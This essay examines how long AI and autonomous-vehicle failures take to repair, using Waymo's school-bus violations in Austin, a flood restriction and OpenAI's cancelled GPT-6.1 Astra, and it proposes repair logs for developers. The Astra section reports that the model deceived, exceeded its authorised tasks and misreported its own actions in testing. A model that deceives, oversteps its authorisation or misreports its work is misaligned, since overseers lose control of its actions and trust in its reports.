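The Austin Independent School District (Austin ISD) has cameras on all 519 of its buses. In a letter to Waymo on 20 November, Austin ISD (2025) counted 19 school bus violations by Waymo cars since the start of the school year, including five after Waymo wrote on 5 November that software updates were in place. In one, a car drove past a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of it was still in the road. The district concluded that the updates weren't working. But FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD captures multiple school bus violations involving Waymo vehicles* dates the last of the 19 to 14 November, three days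 before the rollout ended, so the cars in those five violations may not have had the update yet.

The later violations can't be excused that way. In early December, the district offered Waymo its buses and parking lots for further tests. They spent four hours testing two Waymo cars with seven buses from different manufacturers. Kris Hafezizadeh, the district's head of transport, says in School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* that "another two or three violations" followed. FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses* dates the latest violations to 11, 13 and 19 December and 12 January, and puts the total at 24.

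Waymo told the station that it had seen "material improvement" since the update and was reviewing what it had learned about light patterns from the session with the buses. A few weeks earlier, the company had said it believed its cars now handled these situations better than human drivers, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Austin's figures are too small to show whether the update helped. The district recorded about 1.5 violations a week up to 14 November, and five in the nearly nine weeks after that. If about three of those weeks were school holidays, the old rate would have produced eight or nine violations. If violations occur at random, there was roughly a 15% chance of five or fewer even without any improvement. Waymo has better evidence, because its cars record every bus they meet, but the company gave no numbers in its statement.

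Travis Pickford, an assistant chief of the district's police, said that about 98% of the drivers who received a ticket in the first semester did not receive a second one, whereas Waymo received 24. This comparison is too harsh, because Waymo receives the tickets for a whole fleet, and most individual drivers would probably avoid a second ticket even if they had learned nothing from the first. But a software fix reaches every car in the fleet, so repeated violations after a completed rollout do suggest that the fix was incomplete.

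The violation of 12 January helps to explain what determines how long a repair takes. The National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), describes a Waymo car with nobody in it that met a school bus coming the other way just before eight in the morning. The car was the first vehicle to stop. Its software then sent a question to a remote worker in Michigan: "is this a school bus with active signals?" The bus had its red lights flashing and its stop arms out, but the worker answered "No", and the car drove past. Five human drivers also passed the bus while it was loading.

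This would have happened even if the November fix had worked perfectly and the software had correctly judged whether the car was blocking the bus, because a remote worker told it there was no reason to wait. Preventing that mistake might mean training the remote workers, showing them a better picture, or improving the software's recognition of bus signals so that it doesn't have to ask them.

Signs of other causes appeared much earlier. Waymo attributed only 12 citations to the fault from the August release, all between 25 September and 14 November. Austin alone had recorded 19 violations by then, so Waymo's explanation left out at least seven of them. Education Week (2026) reports that Atlanta's schools had counted nine violations since May 2025, which suggests that the problem there began before the August release.

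On 9 November 2026, the regulator began to examine whether the fix had been adequate, in an inquiry that covers 2,895 vehicles. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the incidents came after Waymo had said the fix was complete. But in Austin's count up to mid-January, 19 of 24 came before then, so the regulator is presumably including later incidents or incidents from other places.

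Waymo replies that it has received no school bus citation since March 2026 (St-Pierre, 2026, *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions*). This is much better evidence of improvement than the company had in January. March to early November contains about 23 school weeks, allowing for the summer holiday. Even one violation every five school weeks would have led to four or five citations, and the chance of none would be about 1%. What made the difference is unclear, but it could have been the light-pattern data, a further update or better remote workers.

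Citations also depend on somebody seeing the violation. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that the recorded cases are probably a small part of the total, because many places have no cameras on their school buses. In a city without them, the problem might have gone unnoticed until a car hit someone.

Diagnosis seems to have been the slow step in this repair. Waymo found one cause within weeks, but the violations had more than one. The session with the seven buses is some evidence that data was missing too, and the question on 12 January suggests that the software was still unsure about bus signals. But the session took only four hours and happened at least ten weeks after the first known case. Waymo could have arranged it much sooner if it had known that it needed the recordings.

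### Taking the cars off the road

A much faster remedy was available. In its November letter, the district asked Waymo to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3:00 to 7:00 p.m. until it had a better fix. According to Hafezizadeh, Waymo "disagreed". The restriction would have suspended service for a little over eight hours each school day.

Waymo did restrict its cars after another failure a few months later. On 20 April 2026, an empty car detected water on a flooded stretch of road with a 40 mph limit but only slowed down. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) records that Waymo changed its maps and weather controls the same day to keep its cars off fast roads that might be flooded. Waymo was still developing the final remedy when it filed the report on 6 May.

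The flood repair took less than a day if the restriction counts as a repair, and more than two weeks if it doesn't. Like an output filter, the restriction prevented the harm but left the fault in place. Restricting service during floods also disrupts few rides, because floods are rare and few people want to travel through one, whereas a restriction during the school run would apply every weekday at the busiest times. Repairs can look slow partly because developers decide to keep the system running in the meantime.

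Waymo might also have been able to return quickly to its software from before 20 August, as OpenAI did when it restored the old GPT-4o in about a day. But Waymo would have lost its other improvements since then, and the violations with other causes would have continued.

### GPT-6.1 Astra

In both cases the public encountered the failure before the developer had repaired it. OpenAI caught a later failure in testing. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026, and *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company expected it to be much better than GPT-6 Astra at working without human help. On 28 September OpenAI confirmed that it would not release the model, which "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety, as quoted in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026).

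Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the company scrapped the launch of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model was more prone to deception than earlier ones and more likely to exceed its task, according to Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*. It did worse than its predecessor on a test of whether it stayed within what it was authorised to do and on another of how it reported its own actions, according to Kanchwala (2026), in *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns*.

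OpenAI had said that GPT-6 Astra never exceeded its authorisation in a test based on a real incident. Its successor therefore seems to have regressed on a behaviour that the company had recently worked on. Interference from other training, a changed reward or new data may have caused this, but OpenAI has not publicly identified a cause in the training.

GPT-6.2 Astra was on ARC Prize's list on 17 November, 50 days after the announcement. That interval may differ from the time the repair took, because GPT-6.2 may already have been in training, and OpenAI presumably knew about the poor test results before it announced its decision. Fifty days would be enough for new fine-tuning and reinforcement learning but perhaps not for new pretraining as well, so GPT-6.2 more likely builds on an existing base model. The stages of the repair are unknown, except that testing stopped the release and the next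 release came seven weeks later.

### Comparing the stages

| Stage | Goblins | School buses | GPT-6.1 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | First count in November, little action until March | About a week after the faulty release had spread | Before release |
| Diagnosis | Probably a few weeks | Up to 38 days for one cause, longer for the rest | Not published |
| Data | Mostly deletions | Four hours, at least ten weeks after the first known case | Not published |
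| Training or coding | Had to wait for a model after GPT-5.5 | Part of the 38 days | Not published |
| Testing | Not published | Up to 6 days | Stopped the release |
| Release | Instruction added to GPT-5.5 in Codex | 12 days | Next model 50 days later |

These durations matter for the optimists' hope that AI will speed up repairs. If a repair takes T days in total, and a tool makes one stage of t days k times as fast, the new total is

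T − t × (1 − 1/k).

Waymo's first fix took 56 days, including 38 to find the cause and write the fix. Doing that part ten times as fast would have cut the total to about 22 days. In the goblin case, about 120 days passed between the first count and the end of the Nerdy personality. If the second analysis took 14 of those days, doing it ten times as fast would have saved less than two weeks. Automatic monitoring that flagged the November count for investigation would have saved far more time.

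The time a repair takes also depends on which event counts as its end. Waymo's repair took eight weeks if it ended when the last car received the update, and more than five months if it ended with the last citation. After 13 months, the regulator had still not accepted it as finished. A developer that counts only the time to release will report short repair times, even for repairs that don't work.

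Collecting examples did not take long in either of the two repairs with known dates, but these repairs are a poor sample. People wrote about the goblins because they were funny and about the buses because children were in danger. Repairs that need 1,000 expert examples, in medicine or tax law for instance, may be slower and less widely reported. The sample also includes no logic failures, such as the car wash answer. Noticing and testing should both take longer for these, because a developer can search for the word "goblin" but no search finds every answer that ignores an unstated requirement.

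### The records that would settle it

The regulator's questions to Waymo would make a good template for other developers. NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), sent on 3 December, asks how Waymo first learned of each incident and which software version the car was running. It asks for the start and end dates of every analysis and test, and for the date, reason and details of every relevant change to the system since March 2020. It also asks how many times each vehicle has encountered a stopped school bus. Dividing the number of violations by the number of encounters would give a failure rate, which is needed to check a claim of material improvement. Waymo could be fined up to $27,874 a day for each failure to answer fully.

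A language model's developer could keep a similar log of every repair. It would record when the first complaint arrived, work started, an experiment confirmed the cause, the examples were ready, training began and ended, testing ended, and the new version went out. The log should record waiting time separately, because otherwise the four idle months in the goblin case would look like a very slow diagnosis. It should also show how many times the developer went back to an earlier stage, and why. Returning to training because tests found damage elsewhere would suggest that shared weights were the problem, while returning to collecting examples because the failure had reappeared in a new form would support the pessimists.

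The log should stay open for about a year after each release and record the failure rate at intervals, to show which repairs lasted. It should also include failures that disappeared with a new model before anyone worked on them, since these are evidence for the optimists' view.

About 200 repairs should be enough, but they would have to be a random sample or all the repairs from some period. If diagnosis were the longest stage in 120 of them, the true share would plausibly be between 53% and 67%, so diagnosis would usually be the longest stage. Developers probably already have most of these dates in the systems they use to track bugs and training runs.
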